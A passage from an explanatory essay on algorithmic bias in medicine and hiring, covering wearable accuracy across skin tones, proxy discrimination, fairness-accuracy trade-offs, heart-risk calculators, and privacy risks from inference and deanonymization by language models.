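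Mulholland and colleagues had 28 adults rest and cycle while wearing three devices. Skin pigmentation had no significant effect on the heart-rate error of the Apple or Garmin watch, and changed the error of a SlateSafety armband by only about one beat per minute. However, the researchers removed outliers before this analysis, so these results apply only to the remaining readings. People with dark skin were 36% of the participants but produced 56% to 62% of the outliers, depending on the device. They also accounted for half of the Apple watch's unexplained missing data and 85% of the armband's. But outliers made up only 1% to 3% of the data, and with ten dark-skinned participants, one or two badly fitting straps could have produced much of the imbalance.

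Hung, Serwa and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones*, found a large gap in accuracy between light and dark skin, but only during exercise. At rest, a Fitbit was off by 2.3 beats per minute for people with light skin and 3.0 for people with dark skin. During hard exercise, the errors were 3.5 and 16.5. The 16.5 figure comes from 26 readings with a standard deviation of 26.5, so a few very large errors probably account for much of it. All eight light-skinned participants were women, compared with three of the nine dark-skinned participants, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to skin tone.

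Body weight may affect the accuracy of wearable heart-rate readings more than skin tone does. In *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*, Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026) tested four watches on 58 people and found that errors varied more among those with darker skin or a higher BMI, though only four people were in the darkest skin group. They cite simulations in which signal quality fell by up to 15% between the lightest and darkest skin, and by more than 60% between normal weight and severe obesity.

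Skin tone probably makes little difference to the resting pulse that a recent watch records overnight, which is mostly what the man with palpitations would be sharing. A doctor has more reason to check readings taken during exercise or readings of blood oxygen. Better sensors may eventually correct the error in blood oxygen readings. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* describes a pilot study in which LED devices overestimated oxygen more and more for people with dark skin as their levels fell, while a prototype that used lasers gave almost the same readings whatever the skin tone.

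### Signals that mean different things

A precise measurement can still mislead if its meaning differs between groups. Suppose that in group A, 40% of people who spend most evenings at home are depressed, compared with 20% of those who go out, and that in group B the percentages are reversed. If the groups are the same size and staying in is equally common in both, 30% of people are depressed whether they stay in or go out, so the habit is useless to a model that has no data on group membership. If group A instead supplies 80% of the training data, the model will estimate a 36% risk for anyone who stays in, including people in group B, whose true risk is 20%.

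The language of depression also seems to vary by race. In the Philadelphia study of Facebook posts, frequent use of "I" and "me" was one of the signs of depression. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared the posts of 868 Americans, half Black and half White, with their answers to a depression questionnaire. The two groups were similar in age and gender. People with more severe depression used "I" more if they were White, but not if they were Black. Models that predicted depression from posts worked fairly well for White users and poorly for Black users, even when the researchers trained them only on posts by Black users.

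A shortage of Black users in the training data therefore can't explain the gap, and training a separate model for each group didn't close it. Separate models would help groups A and B above, because the habit is informative in both, but they can't help if one group's posts contain little sign of depression.

De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the result may reflect Facebook more than Black people's language. Posts are public, many people hide mental illness from public view, and prejudice may give Black users extra reasons to do so. This is plausible, and it suggests that private conversations might reveal more. But a tool that reads public posts would fail Black users under either explanation.

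Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, tested whether predictions of depression from phone data were less accurate for some groups. They collected location, screen use and sleep records from 650 Americans over 16 weeks, and used two weeks of data at a time to predict whether a person's questionnaire score indicated clinically significant depression. The overall AUC was 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. It was 0.46 among people with family incomes below $20,000 and 0.45 among the uninsured.

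The model made some of its worst errors when it ranked people from different groups. When it compared a depressed person who had a job with a healthier person who didn't (because they were unemployed, retired or on disability, for instance), it assigned the higher risk to the depressed person only 43% of the time. When it compared a healthier unemployed person with a depressed person from another group, it ranked them correctly only 38% of the time. A likely reason is that people who are out of work may spend the day at home for reasons unrelated to depression.

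Adler and colleagues note that younger people use their phones more, so a model that links heavy use to depression could rate a healthy young person as at higher risk than a depressed older one. Their own model instead tended to overrate the risk of older people, which shows how hard such errors are to predict. The evidence for particular groups is thin. Only 43 participants were uninsured, and the published error ranges reflect reshuffling the same 650 people, so they leave out the uncertainty from having so few uninsured participants. Adler and colleagues suggest tailoring tools to particular populations, but 43 people are too few to train a tool for uninsured people.

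### People with no data

Most wearable data comes from people who buy wearables. All of Us, a US government programme that gathers health data from volunteers, first let them share records from their own Fitbits and later gave free Fitbits to others. Patten, Preble and colleagues (2026), in *The All of Us Research Program’s wearables dataset*, compare the two groups:

| | Own Fitbit | Free Fitbit |
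|---|---|---|
| White | 77% | 55% |
| Household income under $25,000 | 9% | 23% |
| Serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs | 8% | 16% |
| Median daily steps | 6,867 | 5,797 |

A model trained only on the first group would learn a normal day that is more than 1,000 steps too high for the second.

*Demographic and Socioeconomic Factors Associated with Fitbit Ownership* suggests a much smaller gap. Among 633,547 All of Us participants, the 8% with a Fitbit on record lived in areas with a median household income of $65,999, compared with $64,848 for everyone else. But these figures are averages for large postal areas, which hide differences between neighbours. The 52,860 people counted as owners must also include many who received a free Fitbit, because only 33,946 people in the same data release had shared records from their own device.

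*American Life in Realtime* (2023) introduced a registry intended as a benchmark for fairer health research. The researchers recruited a representative sample of American adults and gave them Fitbits. In 2025 they reported comparing two models for detecting COVID-19, one trained on the registry and the other on All of Us volunteers who had used their own devices. The registry model was about equally accurate across demographic groups. The All of Us model did very well on people like its training volunteers but was much less accurate on the representative sample, particularly for older women and people who weren't White. Testing it only on other volunteers would not have revealed this drop in accuracy. The comparison covers only one illness, but it is the most direct evidence that giving people devices improves accuracy as well as representation.

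Social media data leaves out even more people. Wang and Singh (2023), in *Mitigating demographic bias of machine learning models on social media*, tried to link two national surveys to respondents' Twitter accounts. In a survey of 2,563 people about guns, 661 agreed to the link, and 541 of them had a valid account, enough tweets and complete answers. In a survey of 9,544 people about vaccines, only 473 had usable data. Excluding people who rarely tweeted barely changed the ratio of men to women, but it might have changed the mix of ages or incomes.

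When an applicant has no social media profile, an employer's software may enter zero for followers and posts, which gives her the same score as someone who has an account that nobody reads. If the software instead treats "no profile" as a category, it scores her on how past employees without profiles performed. That category groups an older worker who never opened an account with someone who deleted hers to escape a stalker and someone who is hiding abusive posts.

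Scoring applicants lower for having no social media profile can also cause adverse impact. Suppose 10% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones have no profile, and a screen passes 70% of applicants with a profile but only 20% of those without. Then 65% of younger applicants pass and 50% of older ones do, a ratio of 0.77, even if the software treats younger and older applicants with profiles the same.

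It is safer to score such applicants with a model that uses only the other inputs. This removes the penalty for having no profile, but their estimates will still be less precise and stay closer to the average, so strong candidates may still miss a high cut-off, as in group B. To treat these applicants equally, a firm would have to learn more about them in another way, for instance with a work sample.

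In medicine, a gap in wearable data can be informative, because a patient who stops wearing his smartwatch may feel too ill to charge it. But software should distinguish him from a patient who has never owned one, or it may mistake missing data from people who cannot afford a smartwatch for a sign of illness.

Rebalancing the training data can help when a group is present but under-represented. Wang and Singh's best model for predicting gun ownership from tweets labelled one gender as owners at 0.65 times the rate of the other. After they removed some records from over-represented groups and duplicated some from under-represented ones, the ratio rose to 0.89 and accuracy fell by less than 2%. In the survey, 27% of women and 32% of men owned guns, a ratio of 0.84, so the correction went slightly too far. The original model was right about 77% of one gender and 67% of the other, and a better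 ratio need not close that gap. Rebalancing also can't help people who have no posts.

### A target that understates need

The best-known case of unequal error in medical software arose from what the software was built to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that helped an American hospital choose patients for a programme of extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs without using race, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

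The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients who were equally ill, partly because they had more difficulty getting care. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would have raised the share of automatically enrolled patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

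More data would not have fixed this and could have made it worse. Suppose two groups of equal size both need 10 units of care, but one receives 10 and the other only 8. A model with too few inputs to tell the groups apart predicts a cost of 9 for everyone and so treats them equally. If engineers add purchase records and postcodes that separate the groups, the model predicts 10 for one and 8 for the other. Its cost predictions are now perfect, but the group that already received too little care gets lower priority for more.

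Changing what the model predicted reduced the disparity. When the researchers trained models on the same inputs to predict different outcomes, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, relative to others with the same scores, by 84%. A count of conditions leaves out undiagnosed illness, so if Black patients were less likely to be diagnosed when ill, the true disparity was larger than the measured one.

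Hiring software has the same weakness when it is trained to predict managers' ratings. If managers give one group lower ratings for the same work, a model that predicts the ratings more accurately will also reproduce more of the unfairness. Sales figures may be a better target, provided the firm doesn't give that group the worst territories.

### Details that nobody selected as inputs

Engineers usually choose each input to older kinds of models. A language model reads a whole message, so the spelling, tone and any personal details can all affect the answer.

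In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patient messages and notes in ways that should not affect treatment. They added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, made the wording more hesitant or dramatic, and swapped or removed indications of the patient's gender. They then asked four language models, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinic or receive further resources such as a test. The changes made the models about 7% to 9% more likely to recommend managing at home, and dramatic language had the largest effect. A patient who is frightened or writing in a second language might therefore be less likely to be told to see a doctor.

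The models also made about 7% more errors for women, and this gap remained when the researchers removed indications of gender such as "she" and "her."

In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. Each case came in 32 versions with the same medical facts. One version had no personal description, and the others labelled the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or high-income. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labelled high-income, and often recommended basic tests or none for those labelled low-income. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate.

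Some changes in care based on a patient's social circumstances are reasonable. A doctor might keep a homeless man in hospital overnight because he has nowhere to recover. It is much harder to justify giving a richer patient a different scan than a poorer patient with the same symptoms.

Both experiments tested models that have since been replaced, so the size of these effects may have changed. A hospital can repeat the test on the model it plans to use by submitting the same cases with different wording and labels and counting how often the advice changes. An employer could do the same with application letters. The test shows when answers are inconsistent but not which one is right, so the hospital would also need doctors to judge a sample of the cases without seeing the labels.

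## Data that stands in for race, sex, age or disability, and whether to ban it

A hospital can delete the word "homeless" or "Black" from a case before giving it to a model, but other data can reveal the same facts. A proxy is an input that predicts an outcome at least partly because it correlates with group membership.

Suppose a firm's past recruits came from two groups of equal size, and 60% of the first group and 40% of the second succeeded in the job. In the first group, 80% use a certain website, compared with 20% in the second. Within each group, users and non-users succeed equally often. Four in five users belong to the first group, so the success rate among all users is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. Among non-users it is 44%. Software with no data on group membership would still predict more success for users. If the firm accepts every applicant whose predicted chance of success is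 at least 50%, it accepts 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, so the second group's acceptance rate is 0.25 times the first's.

Knowing whether someone uses the website improves prediction a little, with an AUC of 0.56, but only because it helps reveal which group they belong to. A user from the second group gets a score of 56% when her real chance is 40%, while a non-user from the first group gets 44% when his is 60%.

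Suppose the firm uses a work sample instead. In both groups, 75% of the people who would succeed in the job pass it, and so do 25% of those who would fail. The firm accepts 55% of the first group and 45% of the second, a ratio of 0.82, and 75% of the people it accepts succeed. The groups' pass rates differ because their success rates do, but the work sample also helps identify who would succeed within each group. In the second group, 67% of those who pass would succeed, compared with 18% of those who don't pass.

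An employer can therefore check for a proxy by testing whether the input still predicts the outcome among people in the same group. Most real inputs will fall between the website and the work sample.

An input can also harm a group without being a proxy for it. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, imagine a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so it is a proxy for genetic information. The higher prices would fall mainly on Black customers, but membership isn't a proxy for race, because it would probably predict claims just as well among people of one race.

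### Why deleting the protected trait does not help

The firm in the website example never recorded anyone's group, so it had nothing to delete. Prince and Schwarcz argue that discrimination through stand-in data is almost inevitable when a protected trait predicts the outcome and no neutral data captures the same information more directly. Software that searches for correlations will find other data that carries the missing information. If a regulator also bans the obvious substitutes, such as postcodes, the software will find less obvious ones.

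Collecting more data sometimes solves the problem. In another of their examples, height affects performance in a job but the employer hasn't measured it. Sex predicts height and Netflix viewing predicts sex, so the software may choose people by what they watch. If the employer measured height, viewing habits would no longer help the model predict performance, and a tall woman would no longer lose out because of her taste in films. In car insurance, sex is partly a stand-in for careful driving, which was once hard to measure. Sensors that record sudden stops may eventually make that stand-in unnecessary.

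The gene for Huntington's disease is different because it causes the disease directly. No neutral fact can replace it as a predictor, so giving an insurer's software more data would only help it find better proxies for the gene, such as visits to a support group's website.

Ordinary purchases can reveal whether someone is rich or poor. In *Coming apart?*, Bertrand and Kamenica (2020) tested how well software could guess a person's group from annual surveys of between 15,000 and 22,000 Americans, which covered thousands of products, including Grey Poupon mustard and dishwashers. The groups were of equal size, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The software could tell whether someone belonged to the richest or poorest quarter of households 85% to 89% of the time from purchases and possessions, and about 80% of the time from television, films and magazines.

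Researchers identified people's sex from consumer behaviour almost perfectly. They could still do so after removing every item that predicted sex with more than 75% accuracy by itself, so banning those items would have achieved almost nothing. Combining weak clues also makes predictions more accurate. In 2009, the single most predictive television programme distinguished liberals from conservatives correctly 57% of the time, while the full list of programmes a person watched did so 71% of the time.

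These figures probably overstate how well an employer could infer these traits. Few employers have thousands of answers about each applicant's household, and leaving out the middle half of incomes made the income test easier. But wearable data can be just as revealing. SensorFM, for example, used it to estimate age accurately. A firm that treated daily steps as a sign of energy would mark down people who have difficulty walking, including many who would be excellent at selling software.

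### Employers who look online and clinics that overbook

An applicant's social media profile sometimes states a protected trait, so the employer doesn't need a proxy for it. Acquisti and Fong (2020), in *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination Via Online Social Networks*, invented job candidates, created social media profiles for them and applied on their behalf to more than 4,000 American employers. The profiles suggested that a candidate was Muslim or Christian, or gay or straight.

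Some employers searched for the candidates online. Nationally, interview invitations did not differ significantly between the Muslim and Christian candidates, or between the gay and straight ones. In Republican areas, however, employers showed significant bias against the Muslim candidate.

The national result is less reassuring than it sounds because it includes employers who never looked the candidates up online. If a quarter of employers looked, and those who did cut their invitations from 12% to 8%, the overall difference would be only one percentage point. Something other than politics may explain the bias in Republican areas, because the researchers could randomly assign a candidate's religion but not a county's political leaning.

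The experiment tested how people reacted to a profile, but software trained on those people's decisions could learn the same bias. Deleting the religion field wouldn't prevent this if the software could still read posts about Ramadan.

In medicine, an accurate prediction can disadvantage one group even when nobody is prejudiced. Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so some predict who is likely to be absent and book other patients into the same slots. Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied the effect on waiting times. The most efficient schedule puts the patients with the highest predicted risk of absence into the overbooked slots. Black patients had higher predicted risks, so they were more likely to get those slots and wait longer.

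If two patients are booked into the same slot and each has a 40% chance of missing it, both turn up 36% of the time, and one has to wait despite having kept the appointment. Some patients may miss appointments because they have no car or can't leave work, and a long wait is also hardest on them.

Samorani and colleagues changed the scheduling software to minimise the racial gap in waiting times as well as the usual costs of delays and idle doctors. This removed the gap in both simulated and real data, with no significant increase in scheduling costs. The clinic needs to know patients' race to do this, so it could not use this method if race were deleted from its records. It could also use the same predictions to send reminders or arrange transport, so that patients with high scores would benefit.

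### The fairness-accuracy frontier

*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, *Journal of Political Economy*, 2026) gives a formal way to decide whether a ban makes sense. Its model has two groups and two possible decisions, such as treating a patient or not. Each group's error, *e*₁ or *e*₂, is the average harm from the decisions made about its members. In the simplest case, it is the share of members who get the wrong decision.

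One algorithm beats another if it does at least as well on each of three measures and strictly better on at least one:

*e*₁, *e*₂ and |*e*₁ − *e*₂|

The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome beats. Regulators may disagree about which point on it is best. One might want the fewest errors overall, another the lowest error rate for the worse-off group, and a third the smallest gap in error rates between groups.

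The shape of the frontier depends on whether the inputs are group-balanced or group-skewed. Inputs are balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under the rule that is best for it, and skewed otherwise. Skew can arise when an input is noisier for one group. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a yes-or-no score is right for 75% of one group and 67% of the other. Following the score is best for both groups, with errors of 25% and 33%. An algorithm without data on group membership can narrow this gap only by sometimes ignoring the score. Closing the gap requires ignoring the score completely, which raises both errors to 50%.

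Balanced inputs can arise when the same fact means different things in different groups. In another of the paper's examples, a lender looks at how often people change address. High earners may move for better jobs and low earners because of evictions, so frequent moves are a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other. Suppose half of each group moves often, and treating frequent moves as a good sign is right for 75% of high earners and 25% of low earners. Treating them as a bad sign reverses those figures. In this case, any rule that reduces one group's error increases the other's.

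According to the paper's abstract, reducing accuracy for both groups to increase fairness is "justified" if and only if the inputs are skewed. "Justified" means only that some regulator in the model would choose it. A regulator who cared only about equality would accept errors of 50% for everyone in the first example, but few patients in either group would agree.

### When a ban is worse for every regulator

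A regulator often can't write the algorithm and can only restrict its inputs. In Liang and colleagues' model, the regulator withholds data, coarsens it or adds noise to it before a hospital or employer chooses the most accurate algorithm it can. In 1997, for example, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, grouped law school applicants' test scores into intervals before passing them to the admissions committee.

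In the model, the regulator can garble the data to bring about any outcome achievable with the original data, as long as the hospital or employer finds that outcome at least as good as having no data. If the outcome were worse, the hospital or employer would ignore what the regulator sent.

In the lending example, banning group identity is a mistake. If the lender knows which group a borrower belongs to, it can interpret frequent moves correctly for each group, and each group's error rate falls to 25%. That is better than any outcome available without group identity, whatever weight the regulator puts on fairness. More generally, when the other inputs are strictly balanced, which excludes ties, banning group identity is worse for every regulator the model covers. When the inputs are skewed, at least one regulator loses nothing from the ban.

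In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) make a related argument about college admissions. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, only an algorithm that uses race as an input can learn that those students do better than their letters suggest. It can then correct for the teachers' bias, which a race-blind algorithm would pass on.

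Another result covers regulators who can use group identity. Banning a further input, such as test scores or watch data, makes all of them worse off if the input would change the best decision for someone in the group with the higher error. If the two groups' errors start out equal, the input must change the best decision for someone in each group. The regulator can instead release the input selectively. For example, a university could report test scores only for outstanding students from a disadvantaged group. Some regulators would lose nothing by banning an input that improves decisions only for the group that already has the lower error.

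A complete ban on a kind of data can be best when decisions can't use group identity. In the paper's example, half of each group needs a certain decision, and without further data the error rate is 50% for both groups. A new test is always right for the first group but right for only 60% of the second, so using it lowers the error rates to 0% and 40%. Releasing only part of the test's information also helps the first group more, so a regulator who cares only about the gap between the groups' error rates would ban the test entirely.

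The test lowers the average error from 50% to 20% but creates a 40-point gap between the two groups' error rates. For a regulator who cares about both accuracy and equality, banning it makes sense only if they would accept at least 0.75 points of extra average error to remove each point of the gap. That is a strong preference for equality, given that the test helps both groups.

If group identity is available, the same regulator can do better than a ban by adding noise to the first group's results until they are right only 60% of the time. Both groups then have a 40% error rate, which is better than the 50% they would have under a ban. But compared with releasing the test in full, this harms the first group without helping anyone in the second. The theorem shows that, under its conditions, some alternative is always better than a ban, but that alternative may still be a bad idea.

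### How far employers and clinics meet the conditions

The model fits hiring poorly because it measures fairness by errors. In the website example, accepting users and rejecting non-users has a 44% error rate in both groups, so under the model the rule is perfectly fair, although it accepts 80% of one group and 20% of the other. If the firm could see group membership, its most accurate policy would be to accept everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. Both error rates would fall to 40%, so this policy ranks above the website rule under the model.

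Hardly anyone would call that fair, and if the groups were races or sexes, an employer that did it would be breaking the law in most countries. Liang and colleagues recognise that fairness in hiring might instead mean similar hiring rates. They extend their theorem about the frontier's shape to such cases, but the extension doesn't cover their results on bans. The claim that a ban is worse for every regulator therefore shouldn't reassure an employer worried about adverse impact.

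Employers also face legal limits on using group identity. A regulator could garble the data differently for each group and give the employer an algorithm that doesn't take group identity as an input. But two applicants who differ only in group could then have different chances of getting the job. Liang and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear whether the whole procedure treats people equally. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, conclude that eliminating both unequal treatment and unequal impact is generally impossible.

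Clinics meet the first condition more often. A doctor usually knows a patient's age and sex, and may have a medical reason to use them. Patients and doctors also generally agree that fewer errors are better, so it makes more sense to measure fairness by errors. But no doctor should equalize error rates by making one group's diagnoses worse, for example by adding noise to its scans.

Partial garbling also requires control over the original data. A university can give a committee score bands instead of exact test scores, and a hospital can give its software a weekly summary of a patient's watch data. But nobody can limit the detail in public posts that an employer can read on Facebook. The realistic choice for those posts is probably to ban their use or leave it unrestricted, although an outside screening company could pass on only the job-related ones.

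### Neighbourhood deprivation in heart-risk scores

Heart-risk calculators are a good case for keeping a contested input. They use facts such as age and blood pressure to estimate a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke, usually over ten years. Doctors use the estimate to decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. Britain's QRISK calculator has included a measure of neighbourhood deprivation since 2007, and its successor added self-identified ethnicity in 2008. The currently recommended version, QRISK3, uses both.

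Deprivation can stand in for race, and an employer who marked applicants down for living in a poor area would rightly attract suspicion. But leaving deprivation out of a heart-risk score harms people in poor areas. *Socioeconomic Deprivation* compared ASSIGN, a Scottish calculator that includes deprivation, with one European and one American calculator that don't. The European and American calculators underestimated risk in the most deprived areas and overestimated it in the least deprived, while ASSIGN performed well in both.

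For example, suppose two men have the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol, but one has a true ten-year risk of 11% and the other, who lives in a richer area, has one of 7%. A calculator that ignores deprivation might give both 9%. If the clinic offers statins at 10%, the first man won't be offered treatment he should get. Scotland's population is overwhelmingly White, which suggests that deprivation isn't merely a proxy for race there.

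The theorem also favours keeping an input in cases like this, because deprivation can change the best decision for people whose risk the calculator would otherwise get wrong, and clinics can often use group identity. The score also leads to an offer of help. If an insurer used it to set premiums, the same increase in accuracy would cost the first man money.

The American Heart Association removed race, which the previous American equations had used, from PREVENT, a cardiovascular risk calculator it introduced in 2023. It also offered a deprivation index based on ZIP codes as an optional input. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* found that PREVENT disproportionately reduced eligibility for statins among Black patients. Adding the deprivation index lowered risk scores only for patients who weren't Black, which narrowed the difference but didn't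 remove it.

Lower eligibility isn't necessarily an error, because the older equations tended to overestimate risk. But deprivation evidently doesn't capture everything that race did in those equations. In separate evidence cited in the study, adjusting for socioeconomic status reduced but did not eliminate the difference in mortality between Black and White patients. According to the study, whether restoring race would make the estimates more accurate is a controversial question.

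One objection to using deprivation scores is that they are based on where patients live, so they can be wrong for individuals. A wealthy lawyer in a poor ZIP code gets too high a score, and a cleaner in a rich one gets too low a score. ZIP codes are already in patients' records. Asking patients about their own income or education might be more accurate, but some would refuse and others might feel judged.

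A score can also be based on little data about the people it is meant to help. According to *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, about 80% of the people whose data went into PREVENT were White, and only some of the full group had deprivation data. A deprivation index can't make up for missing measurements, such as blood pressure readings. NICE, which sets clinical standards in England, warns in *Cardiovascular disease prevention* that poor record-keeping makes risk scores less accurate, especially for vulnerable and underserved people.

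Clinics might also respond to the effects of poverty only with pills. That is a reason to do more about poverty, but it doesn't justify giving a man in a poor area a risk estimate that is known to be too low. The case for including deprivation in the score looks strong, as long as researchers keep checking the score against what happens to patients in each group.

### Banning, coarsening or searching for another model

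Suppose 200 people, 100 from each group in the website example, apply for 53 posts, and the firm has both the work sample and the website data. The work sample is passed by 55 people from the first group and 45 from the second. If the firm hires only those who passed and also use the website, it hires 44 people from the first group and 9 from the second, and about 42 of the 53 succeed. If it ignores the website data and picks 53 at random from those who passed, it hires about 29 from the first group and 24 from the second, and about 40 succeed.

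The firm therefore gains about two successful recruits by using the website, and the second group loses about 15 jobs. A ban is easy to defend here, because the website has no predictive value within either group and the firm has a better input. A ban is also easier to check than most other rules, because an inspector only has to find out whether the software received the data.

Bans work less well when many other inputs carry the same information, as in Bertrand and Kamenica's shopping data. Bans can also make employers rely on worse evidence. Liang and colleagues cite models of university admissions in which a ban on using group identity leads universities to rely on proxies, which reduces both efficiency and equity.

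One alternative is to limit how strongly an input may reveal a person's group. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law article, suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on this "proxy power" over time. The website would be an obvious input to cap because it correctly identifies a person's group 80% of the time but predicts success only 56% of the time. A cap would be harder to apply to an input that predicts both fairly well.

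Coarsening suits an input that mixes useful detail with revealing detail. A graduation year reveals someone's approximate age, but having a degree reveals much less. An employer that needs people to arrive by 7 a.m. could ask whether they can, without collecting their addresses. But coarsening can discard information that matters, and it treats people on either side of a boundary differently. If a committee sees test scores only in ten-point bands, 159 and 160 may look ten points apart while 160 and 169 look the same.

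The firm could instead keep its data and search for a model that is about as accurate but has less adverse impact. Several models often make nearly the same number of mistakes, but about different people. The firm needs data on group membership for this search, at least for testing, even if the final model never uses it. One method is to include group membership while fitting the model, then score every applicant with group membership set to the population average. In the website example, this removes the website's influence completely while preserving most of the value of the work sample.

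Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that there is no general conflict between fairness and accuracy, because accuracy is always relative to a target that somebody chose. Suppose a hiring model predicts how similar applicants are to current employees. Making the model fairer may make it less accurate at predicting similarity but better at finding good workers. This is a good reason to examine the target first.

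Cofone goes too far in suggesting that fairness defined as equal error rates can't conflict with accuracy. In the example with error rates of 25% and 33%, even if the target were flawless, an algorithm without access to group identity could equalise the rates only by raising both to 50%.

A model may also look better than another because of chance in the sample. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) provides statistical tests that account for this. It estimates the frontier from a limited sample, then tests whether an existing algorithm lies on it and whether excluding an input altogether is optimal. In a hiring dispute, evidence that the employer's algorithm falls short of the frontier could help an applicant show that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

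The main analysis measures fairness by the gap in errors, so an applicant challenging unequal selection rates would need to adapt it and get access to the employer's data. The employer already has that data and can run the search before rejecting anyone. It should then test the chosen model on new applicants, because searching through hundreds of models makes overfitting more likely.

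## Privacy, pressure to disclose, and changed behaviour

A proxy can harm people even if no employer or clinic acts on it, because it may reveal something they wanted to keep private. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers to predict traits that included sexual orientation, religious views, intelligence and use of addictive substances.

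Their model distinguished gay from straight men in 88% of cases, and Black from White Americans in 95%. These figures are AUCs, which measure how often the model correctly ranks a pair of people, one from each group. Labelling individuals is harder. If 50 of 1,000 men are gay, both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and an employer accepts wrongly flagging 10% of straight men, the software would flag about 32 gay men and 95 straight ones. About three quarters of the flagged men would be straight, but a prejudiced employer could reject all 127.

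Ordinary data can also reveal information about people's health. For example, Facebook posts helped to predict pregnancy, and watch records helped to identify people on mental health medication.

Language models can infer personal facts from ordinary writing alone. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. The writer never names a city, but Melbourne is known for that manoeuvre. On a set of Reddit profiles, the best model's first guess at facts such as location, income and sex was right about 85% of the time. A skilled investigator could use the same clues, but would cost far more than the model.

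Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to identify people from their online posts. They tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave a summary of each person's posts to a model that could search the web. It identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no guess about nearly all the others. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

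People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles were much easier to identify than most. But they also tested the model on 33 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. They believe it identified nine of the scientists, although they couldn't fully verify this.

An employer would probably work in the other direction, starting with an applicant's name and looking for her anonymous accounts. Many applicants won't have one, which makes false matches a bigger problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants have an anonymous account, and the software finds the right one for 67 of them and a wrong one for 7. If it also assigns a stranger's account to 7% of the other 900, that adds 63 wrong matches, so 70 of its 137 matches, about half, are wrong.

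### Whether a flow of data fits its setting

The man with palpitations wants his doctor to see his sleep record but may not want an employer to see it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains this with contextual integrity, a test of whether a flow of information follows the norms of the setting it came from. To apply it, we identify whom the information is about, what kind it is, who sends and receives it, and on what terms. If a new flow breaks the setting's norms, anyone who defends it has to show that it serves the setting's purposes and values better than the old norms did.

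| | Fitness record shown to a doctor | Fitness record shown to an employer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient | The applicant, or the company that made her watch |
| Information | Six months of pulse, sleep and steps | The same |
| Terms | The doctor keeps it confidential and uses it to treat him | The firm may keep it and use it to reject her |
| Purpose of the setting | Diagnosis and treatment | Finding someone who can do the job |

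The doctor's use of the sleep record clearly fits the usual norms. The employer's use breaks them, and it is hard to defend for a sales job without evidence that an applicant's sleep predicts her later sales. The employer has a stronger case when hiring a long-distance lorry driver, whose tiredness could kill someone. Even then, a doctor could read the record and tell the firm only whether the applicant is fit to drive.

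The test also explains why a post being public isn't enough to justify an employer reading it. Someone who writes about her religion for her congregation has not offered the post as part of a job application.

However, existing norms can be bad. Employers once routinely asked women whether they planned to marry, and the question would have passed a test that only compared new practices with old ones. The second step, which considers purposes and values, is meant to catch such cases, but people may disagree about them. An employer might say that hiring exists to find the most productive worker, while an applicant might say that it should also leave her private life alone.

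### Why consent may not protect people

Peppet (2011) argues in *Unraveling Privacy* that letting applicants decide whether to share their data can itself destroy privacy, because those with favourable information have a reason to share it and everyone else then looks suspicious. The reasoning comes from 1981 work by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom on why sellers reveal the quality of their goods.

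Suppose applicants have sleep scores from 1 to 5, with equal numbers at each score. They can prove their scores with watch data but cannot misreport them. The employer prefers high scores and assumes that anyone who doesn't disclose a score has the average score of those who don't.

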